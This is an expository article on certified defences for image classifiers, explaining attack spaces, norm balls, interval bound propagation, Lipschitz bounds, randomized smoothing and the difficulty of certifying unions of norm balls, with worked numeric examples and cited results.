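# Certified defences and the formal description of attack sets

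## What an attack space is and what a certificate proves

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which receive the photograph as a list of pixel brightness values, compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of how classifiers fail under deliberate interference to two groups, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy. In 2013 the two groups independently showed that small changes to the pixel values, often too small for a viewer to notice, can make a classifier return the wrong label. Szegedy's group called the altered inputs adversarial examples, a term still in use.

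More than a decade of research has not removed the weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using old, standard methods on publicly available models, then gave the images to commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In tests of whether the images could make six systems misidentify people or could evade content filters, the attacks worked between 22% and 100% of the time.

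A certified defence addresses this weakness with a proof that, for a given input, no change from a stated set can alter the classifier's decision. The proof therefore requires someone to specify the set first. This is easy for small shifts in pixel brightness but harder for a rotated photograph, a sticker on a road sign or a reworded sentence. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue that the lack of a rigorous formulation of such sets holds certified defences back.

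### The game and its rules

Researchers often pose robustness as a game between a defender and an attacker. In the version Dai and colleagues use, the defender chooses a method for producing a model, knowing which changes the attacker is allowed to make. The attacker, who may know the defender's method, chooses an algorithm for making those changes. The defender trains and deploys the model, and the attacker's algorithm alters each test input before the model receives it. The defender wins if the error on altered inputs stays below one threshold and the error on unaltered inputs stays below another.

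The limits on the attacker sit in a single object, the attack space. This is a map T that assigns to each input x a set T(x), which holds every input the attacker may put in x's place. In symbols, T : X → 2^X, where X is the set of all possible inputs and 2^X is the collection of all its subsets. (Papers also call T a perturbation set or, more loosely, a threat model.) The example that Dai and colleagues give is

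T(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 0.5},

the set of all inputs whose straight-line distance from x is at most 0.5. Nothing in the definition of T requires a distance, though. T(x) could just as well be every rotation of a photograph by up to ten degrees, or the dozen sentences that result from swapping one word for a synonym.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons to limit the attacker. The first is that no classifier withstands an attacker without limits, who could change an image until it shows something else or flip bits in the network's stored weights. The second is that a robustness claim without stated conditions is usually either impossible or trivial to refute, so it is no use as science. The paper's threat model is wider than T because it also covers the attacker's goals and knowledge. The paper recommends assuming that the attacker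 knows everything about how the defence works.

T fixes what the attacker may do and leaves open how the attacker goes about it. Take a model M and an input x with true label y. Somewhere in T(x) there is a worst point, the one with the largest loss, where the loss ℓ is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is:

P(x, y, M) = arg max over x′ in T(x) of ℓ(M(x′), y).

Dai and colleagues call P the ideal attack. In practice, nobody can compute it for a neural network of useful size. Attackers instead run an attack procedure, an algorithm that searches T(x) for a bad point. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves back to a nearest point in T(x) whenever a step leaves it.

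People use the word "attack" for the space, the worst point in it and the search for that point, which causes confusion when they read results. If PGD finds a point in T(x) that the model gets wrong, the model is not robust at x, but if PGD finds none, such a point may still exist. If a procedure strays outside T(x), its success has no bearing on the defender's claim. This happened in 2024, when researchers reported that they had broken a defence called the multi-resolution self-ensemble. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) traced the result to faulty code, which had let the attack shift pixel values by as much as 160/255 of the brightness range when the limit was 8/255. Within that limit, the defence kept a meaningful part of its robustness. Carlini and colleagues had already explained that showing a defence fails outside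 its stated attack space can be useful research but does not break the defence.

### Norm balls

Most work on certification uses attack spaces built from norms, which measure the size of a list of numbers. A picture with three pixels can show how norms differ. Its brightness values are (0.2, 0.5, 0.7), where 0 is black and 1 is white. One attacker brightens every pixel by 0.1. Another brightens only the first pixel, by 0.3.

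| Change to the three pixels | ℓ1 (sum of the changes) | ℓ2 (Euclidean length) | ℓ∞ (largest single change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| (0.3, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The ℓp ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs whose difference from x has ℓp norm at most ε. So the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.3 contains both altered pictures, while the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains only the evenly brightened one. For a picture of two pixels, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball a circle and the ℓ∞ ball a square (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*).

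Image files commonly store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so researchers quote ℓ∞ radii as fractions of 255. A radius of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to eight steps. An ℓ2 radius limits the overall size of the change, which the attacker can concentrate in one pixel or spread across many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel, 80 in each of ten pixels, 25 in each of a hundred, or 8 in each of a thousand.

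### What a certificate proves

A certificate for a classifier f at an input x is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in T(x).

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, shows what such a proof can look like. Suppose a program computes the score x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 2 from three pixels and answers "day" if the score is positive and "night" otherwise. The picture (0.2, 0.5, 0.7) scores 0.6, so the answer is "day", and an attacker must lower the score by at least 0.6 to get "night". The weights (1, 2, 2) have Euclidean length 3, so a change of ℓ2 length ε can lower the score by at most 3ε. The answer therefore stays "day" for all of the infinitely many pictures less than 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 away from the original. The same reasoning gives the radius |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ for any two-label linear classifier with weights w and constant b.

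A certification method is sound if it issues a certificate only when no point in T(x) changes the decision. It is complete if it issues one whenever this is true. In the example, the exact limit is 0.2, because a change of that length in the worst direction brings the score to zero. A method that certified changes only up to length 0.1 would be sound but incomplete. A method that certified changes up to 0.25 would be unsound, so its certificates would not prove that the decision holds.

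Researchers often give up completeness because it requires too much computation. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, exact verification is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Li and colleagues found that exact methods could handle networks of about 100,000 units if they had been trained to be easier to verify, and about 10,000 otherwise. Most methods that scale further are sound but incomplete. When one of them fails to certify an input, either the input is vulnerable or the method was too imprecise to prove it safe, and the output does not show which.

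A certification method can also relax soundness slightly, provided that the amount is stated. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, estimates the vote from a sample and so has a small probability of error. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and an error probability of 0.001 for small photographs.

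Rounding is another source of error, because proofs assume exact real numbers and computers only approximate them. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) searched just inside the computed radius for changes that flip the decision. On random linear classifiers, where the formula above should be exact and no such changes should exist, the search succeeded more than half the time when ordinary computer arithmetic also measured the size of the change. It succeeded less often, but still sometimes, under a strict measure of size. The paper's remedy is to compute with intervals that are sure to contain the true value. The theory still holds, but users rely on implementations, which have this flaw.

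A sound certificate shows that a decision is stable, but as Brau and colleagues stress, a stable decision can be wrong. A program that answers "cat" to every picture qualifies for a certificate for every input and every attack space, because its answer never changes.

In a laboratory test, the defender has the clean input x and asks about T(x), but a deployed system receives some x′ that an attacker may already have altered. The defender then wants to know whether the clean original would have got the same label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) therefore uses the inverse set, which holds every x whose T(x) contains x′. For norm balls of a fixed radius, the inverse set is the ball of the same radius around x′, since distance is the same in both directions. But if the attacker may insert words into a text, the inverse set consists of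 texts made by deleting words from x′, so a proof about insertions would cover the wrong set.

A norm ball can have any radius ε, so a method can look for the largest ε it can certify, which is called the certified radius. If the method is sound, the certified radius can be smaller than the true robustness radius, the distance at which the decision first goes wrong, but never larger. An attack space with no natural size, such as a fixed list of synonyms, has no radius, so the method either certifies the whole space or does not.

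A model's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate for the stated attack space. The figure is meaningless unless that attack space is given. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracies of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Seven years later, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reported 24.8% at radius 2.0, a modest improvement.

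### Surviving attacks and having a proof

The main alternative to a certified defence is adversarial training, which aims to choose model parameters that make the loss at the worst point of T(x) small on average over the training data. Since nobody can find the worst point, the trainer runs an attack procedure such as PGD on each training input and trains the model on the point it returns, so training reduces a lower bound on the loss at the worst point.

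Testing has the same gap. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right after an attack. A better attack procedure can always lower this figure, and better procedures often have. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many seemingly reliable models scored significantly lower when researchers tested them with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of complementary attacks. Random testing is even weaker. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

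Attacks thus bound a model's true robust accuracy from above, and certificates bound it from below. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both bounds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Their adversarially trained network classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and 72.41% under AutoAttack, but with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier certified none of the first ten. A second network, which they trained with certification in mind, classified 79.21% of unaltered images correctly and 68.39% under attack, and they proved it robust on 65.08%.

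The second network's true robust accuracy is known to within about three percentage points, while the first network's could be anywhere from roughly zero to 72.41%. The first network may well be the more robust of the two, but no one can show it. Achieving the second network's narrower range lowered ordinary accuracy by more than nine points, and by almost twenty at the larger radius of 8/255.

The two approaches also require different things of T. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, observe that adversarial training uses no explicit knowledge of the set, only an algorithm that attacks within it. For example, a programmer can write code that adds snow to photographs and train on the results without describing every picture the code might produce. A proof, however, has to cover every member of T(x), including those that no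 procedure has found.

The proof for the three-pixel classifier needed one fact about the ball, namely how far a weighted sum of the pixels can fall inside it. With an ℓ∞ ball, lowering every pixel by ε lowers the score by 5ε, so the limit is 0.12 instead of 0.2. With an ℓ1 ball, the attacker's best choice is to put the whole change into one of the pixels with weight 2, and the limit is 0.3. Each case takes one line of arithmetic because the ball has a formula. There is no such calculation for the set of all pictures that a snow program can produce. What must a defender know about T before proving anything about it?

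## How certification methods use the description of the attack set

Dai and colleagues make their claim about certified defences in an appendix, among open problems for models that must withstand several kinds of attack at once. Researchers, they write, have no good formulation of the space of attacks they want models to resist. Better formulations would help people design defences, especially certified ones, which "need a rigorous formulation of the attack space". They do not argue for this need, apart from remarking elsewhere that certified defences use the geometry of the attack space. The missing argument probably goes like this:

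1. A certificate makes a claim about every member of T(x).
2. T(x) has too many members to check one by one.
3. So the proof must use some structure of T(x) that covers all the members together.
4. Only a precise description of T(x) supplies that structure.

By definition, a certificate covers every member of the attack set. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the set of permitted inputs and the property to prove as the two things that someone has to define before verification can start.

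The point about size holds for norm balls by an absurd margin. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, each value can take up to 17 levels, so the ball holds up to 17³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with more than 3,700 digits. It fails for small sets. If the attacker has a dozen rewordings of a sentence to choose from, the defender can run the model on all twelve, and the results are the proof. (Even then, the defender needs the list.)

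The last two steps are harder to judge, because "structure" and "precise" could be read as strong or weak requirements. How much the defender has to know about T(x) depends on the method.

### Dual norms

A linear classifier gives a picture x the score w·x + b. If an attacker adds a change δ to the picture, the score changes by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change in its pixel. To certify a picture with a positive score, the defender has to know the lowest value w·δ can take when δ has norm at most ε.

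Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, independently of the others. To lower the score the most, the attacker subtracts ε from each pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to each pixel with a negative weight. The score then falls by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights.

Under an ℓ1 limit, the absolute changes to the pixels can sum to at most ε, and each unit of change to pixel i can lower the score by |wᵢ|. The attacker lowers the score most by changing only the pixel with the largest |wᵢ|, which reduces it by ε times the ℓ∞ norm of the weights.

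The dot product w·δ equals ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, it is lowest when δ has length ε and points in the opposite direction to w, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂.

In all three cases, the score can fall by at most ε‖w‖_q over an ℓp ball of radius ε, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, proves this bound, and for every w some δ in the ball lowers the score by exactly this amount. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. The three limits for the three-pixel classifier are therefore its score of 0.6 divided by the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of its weights.

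The proof thus uses only one number from the ball, the lowest value that a weighted sum takes within it. The proof would also work for any other set for which someone can compute that number or a guaranteed lower bound on it.

### Interval bound propagation

A neural network alternates weighted sums with steps such as ReLU, so one application of the dual norm is not enough. Interval bound propagation instead goes through the network one layer at a time. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) turned this old idea from interval arithmetic into a practical way to train networks.

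The method starts with a range for each pixel and computes a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer. For a weighted sum, the centre of the new range is the weighted sum of the old centres plus the bias. The new half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the range of its output.

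Here is a network with two pixels and two neurons:

u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

v = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = u − v − 0.5

The classifier outputs "day" if the score is positive. For the picture (0.6, 0.4), u is 1.0, v is 0.2 and the score is 0.3. The attacker may change each pixel by up to ε.

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Pixel x₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
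| Neuron u | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Neuron v | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Score, from the ranges of u and v | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| Score, true range | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

At ε = 0.05 the computed range stays above zero, which proves that the answer is "day" for every permitted picture. At ε = 0.1 the computed range extends below zero, so there is no certificate, even though the true range is still positive. In this example the method can no longer certify the answer from ε = 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

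The computed minimum of −0.1 combines the lowest u with the highest v. But u is lowest when x₁ is 0.5, and v is highest when x₁ is 0.7, and no picture has both values. Once the method reduces each neuron to a range, it loses the information that both neurons depend on the same pixel. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) analyses this loss for networks without ReLU steps. It finds that the tightest box comes from multiplying the layers' weights together before taking absolute values, so that terms of opposite sign cancel. Going layer by layer takes absolute values before these terms can cancel. In the example, both ReLU steps pass their inputs through unchanged at these radii, so the score is 2x₂ − 0.5. The pixel x₁ has no effect on the score, yet it accounts for half the width of the computed range.

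A tighter method keeps the weighted sums intact until the end. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents software that does this for almost any network. The software draws one straight line above and one below each curved or bent step, such as ReLU, and combines the lines into one weighted sum of the pixels that never exceeds the network's score on the attack space. It then finds the lowest value of that sum over T(x). For the two-pixel network at ε = 0.1, the sum is 2x₂ − 0.5 and its lowest value is 0.1, which certifies the picture.

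For an ℓp ball, the software does the final step with the dual norm. Xu and colleagues also tried a different kind of set, in which the attacker may replace up to a fixed number of words in a sentence with listed synonyms. To find the lowest value over this set, the software goes through the sentence word by word and records the lowest total so far for each number of replacements used. The rest of the method stays the same, but the set also matters before the final step. The straight lines around a ReLU step are valid only over the range of inputs that the step can receive, and this range depends on T(x). The software therefore has to bound that range first, often with interval bound propagation because it takes little compute.

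Boxes are attractive mainly because computing them takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues found that the bounds were loose for ordinary networks but tight for networks they had trained to do well on those same bounds. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, they raised the best certified accuracy for a single model from about 22% to 32%.

### Lipschitz bounds

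Another family of methods skips the layer-by-layer ranges and limits how fast the scores can change. A function f is L-Lipschitz if ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair of inputs. The defender needs L and the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If the scores cannot move far enough to close the gap, the label cannot change. With Euclidean length on both sides of the inequality, the certified radius is

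margin / (√2 · L).

The factor of √2 appears because the attacker can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time. If the vector of scores moves a distance of at most Lε, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 · Lε.

In a network, L is usually the product of the largest factors by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. For Euclidean length, this factor is the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix. ReLU does not increase L because it never moves two numbers further apart. In the two-pixel network, the first layer stretches every vector by √2 and the last layer by at most √2, so L is 2. The formula has no √2 when there is a single score, so the certified radius is 0.3 / 2 = 0.15, which is also the true limit.

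The bound is exact here because the first layer stretches every direction equally. In most networks, each layer stretches a different direction the most, and no single change to the input lines up with all of them, so the product is much too high. Brau and colleagues point out that a large margin doesn't show robustness unless L is known and small. Designers therefore build networks with L fixed at 1, but such a network may still have tiny margins, and its certificates then cover changes too small to be useful, so training has to enlarge the margins as well. For years these networks performed poorly even on modest image collections and much worse on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports scaling them to billions of parameters, partly by learning orthogonal weights, which preserve length in every direction.

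The attack space is represented in this proof by the norm in the inequality, so a constant L for one norm yields certificates for that norm. For a linear classifier, L is the dual norm of the weights. For a network with several scores, the factor √2 also depends on the norm. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) gives this factor as 2^((p−1)/p), which is 1 for ℓ1 and √2 for ℓ2, and approaches 2 for ℓ∞. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the radius from Hölder's inequality, as in the linear case.

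A defender can convert a certificate from one norm to another, but the resulting guarantee is usually very weak. An ℓ∞ change of size ε to d pixel values has a Euclidean length of up to ε√d. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 therefore covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius about 0.0013, a third of one brightness step. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) make the related criticism that Lipschitz defences use specialised architectures, which suit one norm and do not naturally extend to others.

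### Randomized smoothing

With randomized smoothing, the defender picks a noise distribution and then works out which attack space the guarantee covers. Cohen and colleagues analyse Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the underlying classifier f gives most often on noisy copies of the input.

Suppose f outputs "day" for a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies of x. An attacker who changes x by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. The defender needs to know how far the "day" share can drop.

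The only fact about f that the proof uses is p, so it must hold for the worst classifier with that share. When the cloud moves, points further along the direction of δ become more likely and points further back become less likely. The ratio of a point's new likelihood to its old one depends only on its position along that direction. The worst classifier therefore labels as "day" the points where this ratio is lowest. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to δ, with "day" behind it and "night" beyond it.

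Along the direction of δ, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its centre, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For the "day" side to hold a share p of the original cloud, the boundary has to lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖₂ closer to it, and the share becomes

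Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This stays above a half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64. After a change of length 0.4, "day" still has at least 68% of the votes. After a change of length 0.7, "day" is guaranteed only 45%, so "night" could win.

The radius is Euclidean because Gaussian noise is distributed equally in every direction, so only the length of δ matters. Cohen and colleagues also prove that for any change longer than the radius, there is a classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed label flips. So if the defender knows only the vote shares, the set that Gaussian noise certifies is exactly an ℓ2 ball.

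Changing the shape of the noise changes the set of attacks that can be certified. Suppose the noise in each pixel is uniform between −λ and λ, so that the cloud is a cube. If the cube moves by δ, at most a fraction |δ₁|/2λ + |δ₂|/2λ + … of its volume lies outside the original cube. The "day" share can fall by no more than this fraction, so the label is safe while the sum of the |δᵢ|, the ℓ1 norm of the change, is less than λ(2p − 1). *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) states that uniform noise is best for ℓ1 and Gaussian noise is best for ℓ2. A defender can also add noise to something other than pixels, such as a rotation angle, and obtain a guarantee about angles.

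No choice of noise seems to work well for ℓ∞. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) reviews proofs that, for several broad classes of noise, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2, where d is the input dimension. For ℓ∞ the rate is 1/√d, the same poor rate as converting from an ℓ2 certificate.

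Smoothing has the advantage of working with any f, however large, because the proof depends only on the vote. The vote has to be estimated by sampling, which takes time and limits the radius. Nandi and colleagues describe the usual procedure, with 100,000 noisy copies per image and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if f gives all 100,000 copies the same label, this establishes only that p is at least 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

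The certificate is pessimistic because it uses only f's vote and so must allow for the worst classifier with that vote, which few classifiers resemble. If widening the noise raises the vote for an image's label, a better certificate exists for that image. Ettedgui and colleagues found that this was true of nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images under uniform noise. They also prove that polling f with enough different noise distributions brings the certificate as close as desired to the best possible one, although the number of distributions generally grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The certificate is loose because the defender knows too little about f, not because of T, since the defender already has an exact formula for the ball.

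### Approximations from inside and outside

Adversarial training needs only a program that produces members of T(x), so it approximates the set from inside, using a subset of its members. Such a subset can miss successful attacks. Gowal and colleagues attacked a small network's classification of a handwritten eight, using PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts, and the network still labelled the worst image they found "eight". An exhaustive search then found a permitted change to the handwritten eight that made the network label it "two".

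A proof is unsound if it leaves out part of T(x), but it can safely cover more than T(x). Suppose a set E contains all of T(x) and perhaps much more. If the label is the same everywhere on E, it is the same everywhere on T(x). The defender therefore needs only a set that encloses T(x), not an exact description of its boundary.

A certificate can be valid even when the attack set has no formula, which counts against a strong reading of the claim by Dai and colleagues. For example, a dirty lens might darken each pixel by at most 0.05, in patterns that nobody has catalogued. The set of possible pictures has no formula, but an engineer who can guarantee the 0.05 limit can put a box around all of them and run interval bound propagation on the box. The methods above need only a range for each pixel, the lowest value of a weighted sum, or the greatest distance from x.

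But Dai and colleagues wrote "rigorous", which is weaker than "exact", and this weaker requirement still holds because someone has to prove that the enclosure contains the attack space. The engineer can prove this because a physical fact limits the darkening, but nobody can prove it for "every picture that a person would still call a cat" until someone says more about what belongs to that set.

The final proof must be rigorous, but the training before it need not be. SABR, for example, runs an attack to find an adversarial point, then trains on a small box around that point instead of the whole ball. The resulting bound is unsound because it ignores most of T(x), so a separate verifier checks the finished network on the full ball. In a comparison by Melis and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, certified accuracy was 55.99% for networks trained on the full box, 63.61% for SABR,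 and 65.08% for their own network, whose training also combined attacks with boxes.

Replacing an attack set with a larger enclosure can lose a certificate, as the two-pixel network shows. Suppose the attacker can choose any change of Euclidean length up to 0.1. The smallest box around this disc has half-width 0.1 in each pixel, so the right-hand column of the table applies and the picture gets no certificate. With the same attacker and network, the defender can instead use the disc itself for the first layer and switch to boxes after that. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have Euclidean length 1.41, so by the dual norm each neuron moves by at most 0.141 instead of 0.2. The lowest possible score is then 0.017, and the picture gets its certificate. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same idea to text by running each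 listed substitution through the first layer and recording the lowest and highest value of every neuron.

With real photographs, the corners of the box are much further away, which can make the box useless for certification. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 is a standard attack set for CIFAR-10. The smallest box around it lets every pixel move by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the box around every photograph in the collection contains the same uniformly grey picture. The classifier gives that picture only one label, so two photographs with different labels could never both receive certificates from their boxes.

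Boumazouza and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem. They use bounds like those of Xu and colleagues to find pixels that cannot affect a network's decision. If the bounds are too loose, the worst-case score is already wrong before the tool has released any pixels, so the tool gives no result. To address this, they tighten the description of the set by limiting how many pixels may change at once.

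A better description of T(x) cannot remove the looseness that arises inside the network. The ℓ∞ ball is already a box, so interval bound propagation starts from an exact description. Yet on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 35.84%, less than four points above the figure that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018. A specialised Lipschitz network reaches 40.39%. The network with 35.84% certified accuracy classifies only 36.69% of images correctly under attack, so tighter proofs could raise its certified accuracy by less than one point.

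## What it means to certify a union of norm balls

As an example of an attacker with more than one option, Dai and colleagues give two balls around the same input, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. For each input, the attacker picks one ball and then any point inside it, so the attack space is the union

T(x) = T₂(x) ∪ T∞(x).

Both balls have exact formulas, and so does their union, yet unions of norm balls are considerably harder to certify than single balls. The reasons have little to do with how the set is described, so a missing formulation is not all that holds certified defences back.

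### One model and several certificates

A certificate for the union proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in either ball. A model has such a certificate exactly when it has one for each ball, because every point of the union lies in at least one ball and each ball is part of the union. The same reasoning applies to unions of other sets, such as rotations and word substitutions.

A defender who has a verifier for each norm can certify the union by running them all on the same network and counting an input as certified only if they all succeed. If the certificates are statistical, the chance that the union certificate is false is at most the sum of the individual chances. For example, three certificates that each have a 0.001 chance of being false give a union certificate with at most a 0.003 chance of being false.

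The certificates must all apply to the same model, which is easy to overlook with randomized smoothing. Uniform noise suits ℓ1 and Gaussian noise suits ℓ2, but smoothing with each produces two different classifiers. An ℓ1 certificate for one and an ℓ2 certificate for the other do not certify either classifier on the union.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of change, may be robust to neither. Suppose model A withstands only ℓ∞ changes, model B withstands only ℓ1 changes, and the system answers "day" only when both models do. On a daytime photograph, an ℓ1 attacker can change the answer by fooling A alone, and an ℓ∞ attacker can do so by fooling B alone.

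### When no model can satisfy both conditions

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that for some tasks no model can do well on the union. In their example, the label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak features. Each weak feature is the label times a small number, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

With 10,000 weak features and the small number set to 0.02, the sum of the weak features for inputs labelled +1 averages 200, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. An ℓ1 attacker with radius 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1 but can move the sum by only 2. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.04 can hardly affect the strong feature but can move the sum by 400, which takes its average from 200 to −200. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker,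 and one that uses only the sum resists the ℓ1 attacker.

No classifier resists both attacks, because together they can make inputs with opposite labels indistinguishable. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of inputs labelled +1, so that they have the strong feature of a +1 and the weak features of a −1. The ℓ1 attacker can produce the same combination by reversing the strong feature of inputs labelled −1. The two groups then have identical distributions but opposite labels, so whatever share of one group a classifier gets right, it gets the same share of the other wrong. The same holds with the labels swapped. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, and its accuracy on the union is at most 50%, which a classifier that always answers +1 already achieves.

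Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data, so the theorem does not show that photographs have the same problem. It does show that an exact description of the attack space does not guarantee high certified accuracy. Both balls in this task have formulas and each is easy to withstand on its own, yet no method could certify more than 50% accuracy on their union.

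### What training for one norm does to the others

On photographs, networks trained for one norm often have few or no certificates for another. Jiang and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, and certified both at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The ℓ∞ network had a certified accuracy of 36.3% for ℓ∞ but 6.0% for ℓ2. The ℓ2 network had 56.5% for ℓ2 and 0.0% for ℓ∞.

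At these radii, a change within the ℓ∞ limit can be more than three times as long as the ℓ2 limit allows, and a change within the ℓ2 limit can move a single value about sixteen times as far as the ℓ∞ limit allows.

A missing certificate can mean that the network is vulnerable or only that the proof failed, and Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, found apparent examples of both. On a dataset of German traffic signs, they compared an ordinary network with one trained for certified ℓ∞ robustness. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, attacks caused errors on 71.1% of images for the ordinary network, while the specialised network provably erred on at most 36.6%. But at an ℓ1 radius of 3, attacks caused errors on 60.5% of images for the ordinary network and 87.8% for the specialised one. Training for ℓ∞ robustness seems to have reduced the network's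 actual robustness to ℓ1 attacks.

In Croce and Hein's results on handwritten digits, by contrast, a network trained for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 95.6% at that radius but no certificates at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, even though the ℓ2 attacks caused errors on only 2.8% of images. Their exact verifier was practical only for ℓ∞, so they used a looser method for ℓ1 and ℓ2. The network may well resist most ℓ2 changes, but those methods could not prove it. Certifying a union thus requires both a model that is robust under every norm and a verifier that is precise enough for each.

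Attack tests show the same weakness in stronger models. Across ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, *Auto-ART* (2026) found that worst-case robustness over several norms averaged 23.5 percentage points below robustness to ℓ∞ alone.

### Union error

Accuracy on the union can never exceed the lowest accuracy under a single norm, as *S2O* (2026) notes. It can be much lower, because different images may fail under different norms. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), a defence designed for several norms, was tested on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. It classified 28.40% of images correctly under ℓ1 attack, but only 18.23% when the attacker could choose among ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

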